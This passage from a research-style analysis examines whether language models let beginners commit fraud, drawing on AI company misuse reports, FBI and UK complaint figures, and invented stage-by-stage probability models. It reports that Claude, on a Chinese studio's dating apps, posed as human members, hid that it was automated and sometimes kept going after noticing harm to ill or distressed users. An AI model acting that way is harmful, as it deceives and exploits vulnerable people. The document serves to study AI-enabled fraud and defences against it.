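The experiments on content, technical setup and victim handling stopped before anyone lost money. Cases of real fraud could show whether a beginner with a language model ever gets a payment he can keep. AI companies publish reports on customers they have banned for fraud, and police forces count complaints that mention AI. The offenders the companies describe are mostly organised groups or people with technical skill. A few had little skill, but none clearly started without experience, programming ability or criminal contacts.

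### Scam networks in Southeast Asia

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes in unusual detail how a fraud group used a chatbot. Following a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI banned a network of ChatGPT accounts whose users were probably working in or near Poipet, a Cambodian city with a reputation for scam compounds. The group ran investment, romance and gambling scams at the same time, and posed as police officers collecting fines.

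Most of what the group asked ChatGPT to do belongs to the content and victim-handling stages. Its members invented dating profiles and investment experts, and used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to their targets. They generated advertisements for fake investments and images of passports, legal notices, share purchases and trading screens. Their conversations with targets led up to a request for a deposit, fee or fine, and then for a screenshot proving payment.

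The group also used ChatGPT for office work, such as drafting staff announcements, translating messages between colleagues, and recording workers' debts, salary deductions and disciplinary fines. Users made advertisements for "chatter" jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and work permits. Some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts, so some users may have been trafficked. A beginner working alone has no use for most of this help because he has no staff.

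OpenAI describes no requests for help with moving the victims' money. Since the company could see so much of the group's other internal business, this is some evidence that the group didn't rely on ChatGPT for laundering. But the launderers may have used different accounts or another company's model, and OpenAI may have left such requests out of a public report. How much the group benefited is also unknown. Its own messages suggest that it contacted hundreds of targets and that some lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

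Earlier cases look similar. In June 2025, OpenAI (2025) described a job scam, probably run from Cambodia, that offered high pay for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts. The recruitment messages were in six languages, including Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole, but most of the network's requests were for translation between Chinese and other languages. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) covers networks probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, which used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation, translation and replies to victims. OpenAI (2025) also reviewed the more than 40 networks of all kinds that it had disrupted since February 2024, and found that the people it banned were repeatedly adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new operations around it.

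In a case from early 2026, a fake dating agency aimed at young Indonesian men used both staff who typed requests into ChatGPT and an automated chatbot, a combination that OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes as unusual. According to Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns*, paid advertisements sent the men to Telegram, where the scammers set them "missions" that required larger and larger payments. According to internal messages, the scammers targeted hundreds of men at a time and made thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not confirm this. Briefly's *OpenAI shares details from thwarted romance scams, fake law firms* mentions that the users also asked for tax advice. This was the closest any of these requests came to handling money, though tax advice is for people who already have an income.

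### Dating apps with invented members

A model did much more of the work in a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). An app studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play many of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented members talked to at least 25,000 real people. Claude handled about 2.36 million messages in that time. If a person needed three minutes for each one, the same work would take:

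2,360,000 × 3 ÷ 60 = 118,000 hours

That is about 1,475 people working 40-hour weeks for a fortnight.

This is strong evidence that a model can replace human labour in conversations outside a laboratory. The studio still paid real people, who were behind about one in four profiles, to take live video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine. These workers also used another company's model, which suggested replies for them to tap.

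The studio also avoided the hardest part of victim handling, which is persuading someone to make one large transfer. Users spent in-app coins on matching and messaging, so the studio earned money from the conversations. Coins are also an ordinary thing for an app to sell, whereas Daniel has no business that would explain deposits from strangers. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether a model can persuade a victim to hand over their savings, or of how a beginner would collect the money.

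Safeguards did little to stop the conversations. The studio instructed Claude never to reveal that it was automated and to deflect requests for photos or video calls. The instructions otherwise resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and nothing in an exchange showed how the apps made money. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued, sometimes after a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress. Squire found the same pattern in simulated furniture sales.

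Anthropic uses "uplift" to mean the extra harm someone causes with AI, judged by speed, scale and depth. By that standard, the studio gained a great deal. But it already employed developers, so the case is an example of a skilled organisation growing rather than of uplift in the narrower sense of helping a beginner succeed.

### Services that a beginner might use

In August 2025, Anthropic reported on a Telegram bot that gave romance scammers access to several AI models. The bot's operators advertised Claude as the model with high emotional intelligence and offered other models for improving profile pictures. The bot had more than 10,000 users a month. Most of its messages and linked channels were in Chinese, while the scammers' targets were in the United States, Japan and Korea.

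Some of those 10,000 people may be beginners. A bot that writes the replies could help someone who doesn't know the victim's language or what to say next. But Anthropic investigated the bot, not its customers, who might equally be compound workers, experienced scammers or people who tried it once out of curiosity. The figure shows demand for such help, but not how many users ever received a payment.

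The same Anthropic report covers three other criminal services or tools. A Spanish-speaking offender used Claude's coding agent to improve a shop that checked and resold stolen card details. Another offender launched a service selling synthetic identities, and a member of a Russian-speaking forum used Claude to sort stolen computer data into profiles of potential victims. Anthropic presents these cases and the romance bot as a supply chain that runs from data analysis to "monetization". The card shop made money by selling card details to other criminals, and Anthropic describes no help with hiding or moving the proceeds. The shop's owner was technically skilled, and the shop was invitation-only, so Daniel could not have used it.

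### Offenders with little skill

There appears to be no well-documented court case in which a person with no experience, programming skill or criminal contacts used a language model to complete a fraud, though three cases come fairly close.

Police in Japan caught three secondary-school students who had used generative AI in 2024 to write their own programs. The students illegally took out large numbers of mobile phone contracts and resold the lines. They used the model for technical setup. They probably did little victim handling, because they were obtaining contracts from a company and didn't need to build anybody's trust. They still had to find buyers for the lines, which the programs could not do. At their age, they are unlikely to have had long criminal careers, but many teenagers can program, so the case doesn't establish that they would have failed without AI.

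The second case involves North Koreans who get remote programming jobs at Western companies under false identities and send their pay home. Anthropic found that the operators it studied did not seem able to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without Claude. They used it at almost every step:

- For content, they invented careers, qualifications and project histories, and fitted applications to particular jobs.
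- To handle the employer, who is the victim here, they prepared interview answers and asked for help with messages from colleagues.
- They also used it for the job itself. About 80% of their activity was consistent with already being employed.

North Korean IT workers previously needed years of training, which limited how many the regime could deploy. Anthropic concludes that models have removed that limit. This is the best evidence in any case report that a model can help unskilled people do tasks they could not do alone. The workers kept it up for months, for employers who were paying for working code and could see what they produced. But they lacked only technical skill, while a beginner would also lack the support they got from the government that recruited them, which gave them a scheme that already worked and had ways of getting the money home. The FBI puts the scheme's earnings at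 hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

The third person was selling ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This is extortion rather than fraud, but it tests the claim that models make complex technical work possible for people who can't program. The seller, based in Britain, offered packages for 400 to 1,200 dollars. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written the encryption or fixed faults without Claude. The case counts against Hughes and colleagues, who found no significant evidence of beginners building working tools with the criminal chatbots sold on forums. But it is only one case, and Anthropic doesn't report how many people bought anything. The seller had also been active on several criminal forums since at least January 2025 and knew where to find customers.

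In both of its cases, Anthropic inferred a lack of skill from what people asked. But someone who requests every line of code may be unable to write it or may be saving time. The inference is more convincing for the North Koreans, who asked very basic questions, than for the seller, who knew which features ransomware buyers wanted.

### The cases by stage

The table sorts the main cases by the five stages. The last column lists the stages for which the published account describes no use of a model, though the offenders may still have used one.

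| Case | Offender's experience | Stages with model use | Stages without reported model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poipet network | Organised group with staff | Content, victim handling | Planning, technical setup, laundering |
| Job scam, 2025 | Centralised operation | Content, victim handling (mainly translation) | Planning, technical setup, laundering |
| Indonesian dating scam | Organised network | Content, victim handling | Planning, laundering |
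| Dating apps | App studio with developers | Content, technical setup, victim handling | Planning, laundering |
| Romance-scam bot | Customers' experience unknown | Content, victim handling | Planning, laundering |
| Stolen-card shop | Technically skilled | Technical setup | Planning, laundering |
| North Korean workers | Little skill, but state support | Planning (research on jobs), content, technical work, victim handling | Laundering |
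| Ransomware seller | Little apparent skill, but active on forums | Technical setup | Finding buyers, laundering |
| Japanese students | Young, skill unknown | Technical setup | Finding buyers, laundering |

In the cases that involve conversation, offenders used models both to produce content and to handle victims. The least skilled offenders used models mainly for technical work. This fits the experiment where students with AI tools built login pages far more often than students with the web. The laundering column varies least, because no account describes anyone using a model to move or hide stolen money.

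### What victims report

Complaint statistics include small frauds that no company would investigate. The largest set is in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the agency's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of about 1.01 million complaints in 2025, 22,364 were related to AI. Reported losses in those complaints were $893 million, out of $20.9 billion overall.

| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints of that type | AI-related losses | Share of losses of that type |
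|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Advance fee | 105 | 1.4% | $1.6 million | 1.1% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses, and about 74% of those losses involved cryptocurrency. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams largely to organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked workers, so most of the money lost in the AI-related complaints probably went to groups like the one OpenAI found in Poipet. Advance-fee scams, the easiest kind for a beginner, accounted for only 105 AI-related complaints, with an average loss of more than 15,000 dollars.

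These figures almost certainly miss most uses of language models. Barracuda's researchers estimated that models were writing 14% of business email compromise messages by April 2025, yet only 0.5% of the complaints about that crime were related to AI. The first number counts emails sent, which may include many that fooled nobody, while the second counts people who complained. But we would expect a gap of about 26 times if victims rarely know whether a person or a model wrote a message. Victims can spot a cloned voice or a strange video more easily than a well-written email.

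The FBI makes a similar point, that many victims don't realise AI was involved, but its argument is weaker. It compares AI-related investment losses of $632 million with total investment losses of more than $8 billion. The same difference would appear if most of those scams didn't involve AI. Some of the AI-related complaints may also be about something else, such as a fake investment advertised as an AI trading system.

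The category also covers far more than language models. Chen and colleagues report 10.3 million dollars in losses to phishing that involved language models, but this appears to be the FBI's total for phishing and spoofing related to AI of any kind, including cloned voices.

The City of London Police, the UK's lead force for fraud, published its first Report Fraud Annual Assessment in 2026. Victims identified AI as a factor in 956 reports in the 2025/26 financial year, up from 193 the year before, and the losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. Investment fraud was again the largest group. Victims typically described a video in which a celebrity or other public figure seemed to recommend an investment, and some believed that criminals had cloned their voices to get past telephone banking checks. The increase could reflect more use of AI in fraud, more people knowing about deepfakes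 and looking for them, or both. The figures can't show whether more beginners are committing fraud, because victims know little about the software an offender used and even less about the offender's experience.

*AI-driven fraud as an emerging cyber risk* (2026) covers 167 documented cases of fraud involving AI or deepfakes from 2019 to 2025. Cases rose sharply after 2022, when generative AI became widely available, and the victims shifted from companies towards individuals. Easier conversation could explain the shift, because scammers who spend less effort on each victim can target people with little money. Easier production of fake celebrity videos could also explain it, because these videos reach individuals rather than finance departments.

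The study also credits regulation in China with reducing people's exposure to this kind of fraud. However, its 167 cases are spread over seven years and many countries, so a few more or fewer news reports could change a national pattern. The collection is less than 1% of the number of AI-related complaints the FBI received in 2025 alone, and it is likely to favour frauds large or strange enough to be written about. Collections like this also contain a lot of synthetic video and audio. Compare the Cloud's *81% of AI Fraud Cases in 2025 Relied on Deepfakes* reports that the news site Cybernews counted fraud cases in a public database of AI incidents and found that four out of five in 2025 involved deepfakes. A fraudster who used a chatbot to write a letter would be unlikely to appear in such a collection.

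### Why beginners are hard to see

An AI company would probably not notice Daniel. If 40 families each send him four messages and he asks a chatbot to draft every answer, he requests 160 drafts. Matching the dating studio's traffic in one fortnight would take nearly 15,000 people like him. His requests would also look innocent, because many honest people want help describing a cottage or answering a question about parking.

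The prominence of organised groups in company reports is weak evidence that they are the main users, because companies select which cases to publish. Anthropic finds misuse partly by searching large numbers of conversations for patterns and partly with classifiers, programs that flag potentially harmful requests and answers. It describes the cases in its September 2026 report as the most notable and novel it has found, not as typical misuse. Its study of computer attacks covered only the 832 banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, and an amateur who gives up after a few questions leaves little detail.

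Each company also sees only its own product. The dating studio used models from different companies for different jobs, and Anthropic learned about the whole arrangement only because it investigated in depth. AI companies can't see when someone runs an uncensored model on a private computer. Payments are even harder for them to see because they go through banks, apps and cryptocurrency wallets. An AI company would learn about laundering only if the offender asked its model for help or mentioned it.

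Police can trace the payment but have little reason to ask whether a suspect used a chatbot. To convict Daniel, a prosecutor needs the false listing, the family's payment and his name on the account. Whether he wrote the listing himself makes no difference to the offence. Official statistics have only recently begun to cover the use of AI in fraud, and they depend on what victims noticed. The FBI has no AI figures for complainants aged 60 and over from before 2025, so there is no earlier year to compare with. The UK's National Assessment Centre (2026), which analyses serious crime for the government, judges that both organised groups and individual criminals are almost certainly still drawn to fraud. It also describes criminals lowering the barriers to entry with fraud-enabling products, social engineering and generative AI. It names these three together, so its judgement doesn't separate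 what a model adds from what a bought kit already provided.

Beginners who fail leave even fewer records. Suppose that 1,000 beginners attempt a fraud each year, 2% of them get paid, and one in ten of those ends up in court (all invented figures). That makes two court cases a year. If language models doubled the number of people who tried, there would be four, and nobody could tell the increase from chance. The 1,960 who failed might alarm a few families, but they would leave no complaint that identified them and no case to study.

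A better source would be the phones and computers that police seize from people arrested for small frauds. These devices can hold both chat history and banking records, so an investigator could see which tasks the person gave to a model, what they had tried before, and where the money went. Researchers would learn more about beginners from a few hundred such cases, including people caught at their first attempt, than from another year of reports on syndicates.

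## Whether easing some stages matters when others stay hard

Language models help with content, technical setup and conversation, but there is little sign that they help with laundering. How much extra fraud this causes depends on how the stages combine. If a beginner has to get through every stage on his own, his overall chance of success is the product of his chances at each stage. If each stage can handle only a certain number of frauds a month, the stage with the smallest capacity limits the total. The same improvement can therefore have very different effects in the two cases.

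### When the chances multiply

Suppose 100,000 beginners each attempt one fraud, with these invented chances of getting through each stage.

| Stage | Without a model | With a model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 60% | 80% | 1.3 times |
| Content | 30% | 90% | 3 times |
| Technical setup | 20% | 80% | 4 times |
| Victim handling | 20% | 40% | 2 times |
| Laundering | 10% | 10% | None |
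| All five | 0.072% | 2.3% | 32 times |

Completed frauds rise from 72 to about 2,300, even though nine in ten of the people who reach laundering still fail there. Easing some stages therefore matters even when another stays hard. The hard stage still limits how many beginners succeed, because only 10% would do so even if a model made success at the other four stages certain.

In this model, doubling the chance of success at any one stage doubles the overall chance, so laundering is not strictly a bottleneck. It matters most because its chance of success has the most room to rise.

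*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind for different computer crimes. Each multiplies together the chances of success at every step, the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage per success. By that method, if language models also doubled the number of beginners who try, completed frauds would rise 64-fold instead of 32-fold.

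Of the nine scenarios Murray and colleagues studied, phishing by amateurs showed the largest increase in risk from the AI available in late 2025. This is only weak evidence that beginners gain a lot. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for just one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. For phishing, a language model simulated five experts and based its estimates on tests of hacking ability, since the researchers had no suitable test of deception. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

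Multiplying also has to account for who reaches each stage. In the table, 720 beginners reach laundering without a model, and they are probably the more capable ones. With a model, 23,040 reach it, most of whom would otherwise have failed earlier. If the original 720 keep their 10% chance but the newcomers have only a 2% chance, about 520 frauds are completed, roughly seven times the 72 completed without a model.

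### When one stage sets the limit

Now suppose an established group can write enough messages for 1,000 frauds a month, persuade five victims to pay, and launder five payments (again, invented figures). It completes five frauds:

output = min(1,000, 5, 5) = 5

A model that increased the group's conversations a hundredfold would bring in 500 willing victims, but the group could still collect from only five. If it had been persuading two victims a month, the same increase would have let it collect from five instead of two.

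The choice between the two models depends on whether one person's success uses up something that others need. If Daniel learns to write a good listing, others can still learn to do the same, but if he uses a mule's account and the bank freezes it, nobody else can use it. The multiplication model is therefore better for estimating how many beginners complete a first fraud using their own skills and accounts. The capacity model is better for estimating how much an operation steals, or how much all thieves steal when they depend on the same supply of mules.

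A limited supply of usable accounts, shared by everyone who reaches the laundering stage, can cancel the 32-fold rise. The table keeps the chance of getting through laundering at 10% even though 32 times as many people reach that stage. If only 72 usable accounts existed, there would still be 72 completed frauds, and the chance of getting through would fall from 10% to 0.3%.

*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) makes a similar argument about groups that abuse online platforms. He and Loh, who work on fraud prevention at Grab, a ride-hailing and delivery company, argue that a group cannot operate on a large scale, keep its costs low and spread its takings over many accounts at the same time. Software can run thousands of fake customers, and each extra one costs less. But every account that receives money needs its own identity check or recruited mule, so the cost of each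 extra account doesn't fall and may rise. Groups that want to make a profit therefore reuse a few receiving accounts.

This argument is about large groups, but Daniel isn't trying to operate at scale and could manage with one account for a while. According to He and Loh, their reasoning also weakens where criminals can cash out through poorly controlled cryptocurrency services or the automated resale of digital goods.

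### Paying for a hard stage

A fraudster who cannot do a stage himself may be able to pay someone else to do it. Whether the stage stops him then depends on the price and how much he expects to steal.

Suppose a victim has agreed to pay, and a fraudster acting alone has a 10% chance of getting the money safely. A laundering service would succeed 60% of the time and keep 40% of the money (invented figures). On average he would receive 36% of the payment with the service and 10% without it:

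0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

The service is therefore worth 26% of the payment to Daniel, or 78 dollars on a 300-dollar deposit and 13,000 dollars on a 50,000-dollar theft. A 200-dollar joining fee would be trivial for someone attempting the larger theft, but Daniel would need three deposits to recover it. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) makes a related point about attacks on software, where large upfront costs usually force attackers to reach many victims before they profit.

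Paying works only if the seller is honest. If three in four sellers keep the money, the fraudster's average share falls to 9%, and he would do better alone even if joining were free. This is a problem for a beginner with no contacts, but not for a syndicate that has used the same launderer for years.

A beginner can't assume that a fraud service is profitable to use just because somebody sells it. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, suggested that experienced phishers sell tools and services to newcomers because the newcomers overestimate what they will earn. In that case, a seller can make more by renting out a tool than by using it.

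A syndicate can also increase a stage's capacity by buying services. If it replaces many of its writers with a model, it can spend the savings on more laundering. The limit of five payments would hold for a month or two, but not necessarily for a year.

### A holiday cottage and a false romance

The next table multiplies the chances for three frauds that a lone beginner might attempt. All the figures are invented, and each cell gives the chance without a model, then with one. A beginner without a model can still use ordinary web search and translation.

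| Stage | Cottage, own language | Cottage, foreign language | Romance-baiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 60% → 80% | 60% → 80% | 30% → 60% |
| Content | 80% → 95% | 30% → 90% | 30% → 90% |
| Technical setup | 90% → 90% | 90% → 90% | 10% → 50% |
| Victim handling | 50% → 70% | 30% → 60% | 2% → 10% |
| Laundering | 10% → 10% | 10% → 10% | 5% → 5% |
| All five | 2.2% → 4.8% | 0.5% → 3.9% | 0.0009% → 0.135% |
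| Increase | 2.2 times | 8 times | 150 times |
| Extra frauds per 100,000 beginners | 2,628 | 3,402 | 134 |

Romance-baiting has by far the largest proportional increase, 150-fold, because a lone beginner had almost no chance of completing it before. It adds the fewest completed frauds, but if each cottage victim loses $300 and each romance-baiting victim loses $50,000, it causes the most additional loss, about $6.7 million compared with $0.8 million and $1.0 million for the other two frauds. Readers therefore need the number of added frauds and the money lost as well as the proportional increase.

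The capacity model gives a less extreme result for the cottage. Suppose Daniel talks to 40 families in a month, four are willing to pay, and his account lasts five payments. A language model that let him talk to 400 families would find him 40 willing to pay, but he would collect only five deposits, one more than before.

When a syndicate eases one limit on its output, it soon reaches another. Suppose its ordinary workers prepare 20 victims a month for the final request, its senior staff can handle 30, and its launderers can handle 100. If the ordinary workers could hold ten times as many conversations, output would rise only to 30, because the senior staff would have no time for more. If models could then do part of the senior staff's work, output could rise to 100. Only then would laundering limit the syndicate, whereas it limits Daniel almost immediately.

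### Is writing the bottleneck?

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that tests of what a model can do don't measure how dangerous it is, because risk also depends on whether criminals would adopt it and how much harm they could then cause. Criminals are more likely to adopt a tool that is cheap and easy to use, lets them reach many victims, and doesn't make them easier to detect.

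Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. The FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and language models write convincing emails at little cost. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts attacks, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop. It attributed the drop to the closure of Freenom, which had given away web addresses. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing emails is probably not what limits phishing.

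The sudden drop is good evidence that free web addresses mattered to many attackers, but weaker evidence about how much help with writing matters. The figures end in 2024, and Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may have been adopting models gradually. Barracuda later estimated that models were writing half of all spam by April 2025. Counts of attacks also don't measure whether each message became more likely to succeed. Still, the example shows that a minor supply many attackers depend on can matter more than an impressive new ability.

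Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested GPT-4 and two models from 2024 on 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask. When the questions were worded neutrally, the models answered at least 90% of them but got between a third and just over half right. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate because this help sped up known techniques without enabling a complete novice to carry out a whole attack. Later evidence has weakened that judgement more than their general argument. They warned that a more accurate model without safeguards could help novices more, and the coding agent in RAND's later trial solved hacking exercises that almost no human participant had completed.

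They also consider the objection that broad tests may give early warning even if the tests don't measure risk, because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. They accept that their list of factors is incomplete but reply that researchers still have to choose what to study. For fraud, both kinds of evidence are useful, because a capability test can show that beginners no longer need a certain skill, and an economic comparison can show whether lacking that skill was stopping them.

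### Obstacles that better models may not remove

Whether a stage stays hard depends on why it was hard in the first place.

| Obstacle | Example | Likely effect of better models |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Building a page, writing in German | Removes much of it |
| Labour | Answering 40 families | Removes much of it, if the program runs without supervision |
| Access | Getting an account in somebody else's name | Little direct effect where someone checks identity |
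| Trust | Relying on a mule or launderer | May help with persuasion, but cannot make a partner honest |
| Legal exposure | Leaving a payment record | Little effect on the record, and may leave chat logs as further evidence |

Claims that a task will always need human skill have often been wrong. Most students who worked without AI failed to program a login page, but all the students who used it succeeded. Emotional conversation seemed to require a person until people began trusting a program more than a human partner. Closing a large theft may also stop requiring human skill, though syndicates still left it to senior staff in 2025.

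Obstacles of access are different because they depend on rules and other people. A bank that requires proof of identity will still require it however well the applicant writes. But these obstacles can weaken for other reasons. Cryptocurrency and laundering marketplaces have already made it easier for some criminals to move money, though language models had little to do with it. A change in banking rules could make it harder again. So laundering may stay hard for beginners, but we can't infer that it will stay hard "regardless".

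Most stages also contain more than one kind of obstacle. Recruiting a mule, for example, takes both persuasion and a willing account holder. If a model raised the chance of completing the laundering stage from 10% to 15%, the 32-fold increase in the first table would become 48-fold. Small gains at the hardest stage therefore deserve as much attention as large gains in writing.

AI agents make it more important to distinguish stages that only take work from stages that require a real person's identity. An agent can fill in forms, open some kinds of account and buy things for its user. When opening an account takes only an email address and some patience, the agent removes the obstacle by doing the work. When a company verifies identity, the agent can complete the application but still needs a real person to pass the check. If the agent pays with its user's card, the purchase can be traced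 to the user.

Hughes and colleagues found little criminal use of agents up to July 2026. They expect new criminal markets if legitimate businesses learn to automate whole processes with agents, because criminals usually adapt mature commercial tools. The lack of a market in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about later years. Agents seem most likely to change laundering in areas where criminals can cash out stolen value without a strict identity check, which He and Loh exclude from their argument.

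### Competition for the same victims

If fraud becomes easier for everyone, each fraudster may earn less. Herley and Florêncio compared phishing to fishing in open waters, where nobody can keep competitors out. People keep joining until the average return is no better than they could get from other work. Money that one phisher steals is no longer there for the next, and victims become more careful with what they have left.

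As an invented example, suppose scammers together work E thousand hours a month, and each hour earns 100 − E dollars. They keep adding hours until an hour earns only what it costs them, including the wages they could have earned elsewhere.

| Cost of an hour's work | Hours a month | Total stolen a month |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20,000 | $1.6 million |
| $50 | 50,000 | $2.5 million |
| $40 | 60,000 | $2.4 million |
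| $10 | 90,000 | $0.9 million |

When the cost falls from 40 dollars to 10, scammers work 50% more hours but steal much less, because they have run out of easy victims. Herley and Florêncio thought phishing had already reached this point. They cited a survey in which 66% of people had received phishing emails, which left few potential victims whom phishers had not contacted. If they were right, a surge in model-written phishing could mean that scammers are earning less.

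But when the cost falls from 80 dollars to 50, the total stolen rises. Romance-baiting may be closer to this part of the table, because each victim used to take weeks of human work, which limited how many people scammers could approach. Models can also let scammers target people whose languages they could not write. Cheaper conversation could therefore increase romance-baiting losses for some time before competition reduces them.

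There are some signs of saturation. Romance scammers on the forums that Hughes and colleagues studied complained that potential victims were talking to companion chatbots instead, or had become suspicious of automated messages. Some responded by offering more personal contact at higher prices. By 2026, members discussing their finances mentioned low-paid manual work alongside income from fraud. These complaints don't show how much of the change was due to AI, because they come from people in a crowded business who also blamed competition from paid adult-content sites.

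Low earnings don't necessarily keep beginners out of fraud. Herley and Florêncio pointed out that stories of easy money attract people who don't know the real returns, and that newcomers can replace those who give up. A thousand people who each try fraud once and earn almost nothing can cause a lot of harm.

### How defenders respond

Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their models, so their estimates describe what would happen if defenders did not react. In practice, banks, platforms and potential victims do. If warier victims and stricter banks each halved a beginner's chances at the stage they affect, the 32-fold increase in the first table would fall to eightfold.

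One response is to make automated conversation more expensive. *Your Token Is Gone* (2026) proposes answering a suspected scam program with harmless requests that make it produce a lot of text, which its operator has to pay for. The operator can limit the length of conversations or end those that seem unlikely to bring in money. If a conversation brings in 70 cents on average and costs two cents, defenders would have to raise its cost 35-fold to remove the profit. That would be difficult against an operator who sets limits, though strict limits would also cut off real victims who need time to decide.

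Checking where the money goes may work better against large operations. He and Loh tested this on two real cases of abuse. In one, a warning sign was correct only 16% of the time when they applied it to individual customers. When they looked instead for merchants who received payments from an unusually high proportion of customers with that sign, more than 91% of their alerts were correct, and they caught over 99% of the known offenders. The approach doesn't depend on how convincing the fraudsters' messages are. However, He and Loh tested it on past cases. It also requires many payments to the same place, so it would probably miss Daniel's first few deposits.

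Preventing laundering becomes more valuable as models make the other stages easier. In the first table, halving the chance of getting through laundering would prevent 36 frauds among 100,000 beginners without models, but 1,152 among 100,000 with them.
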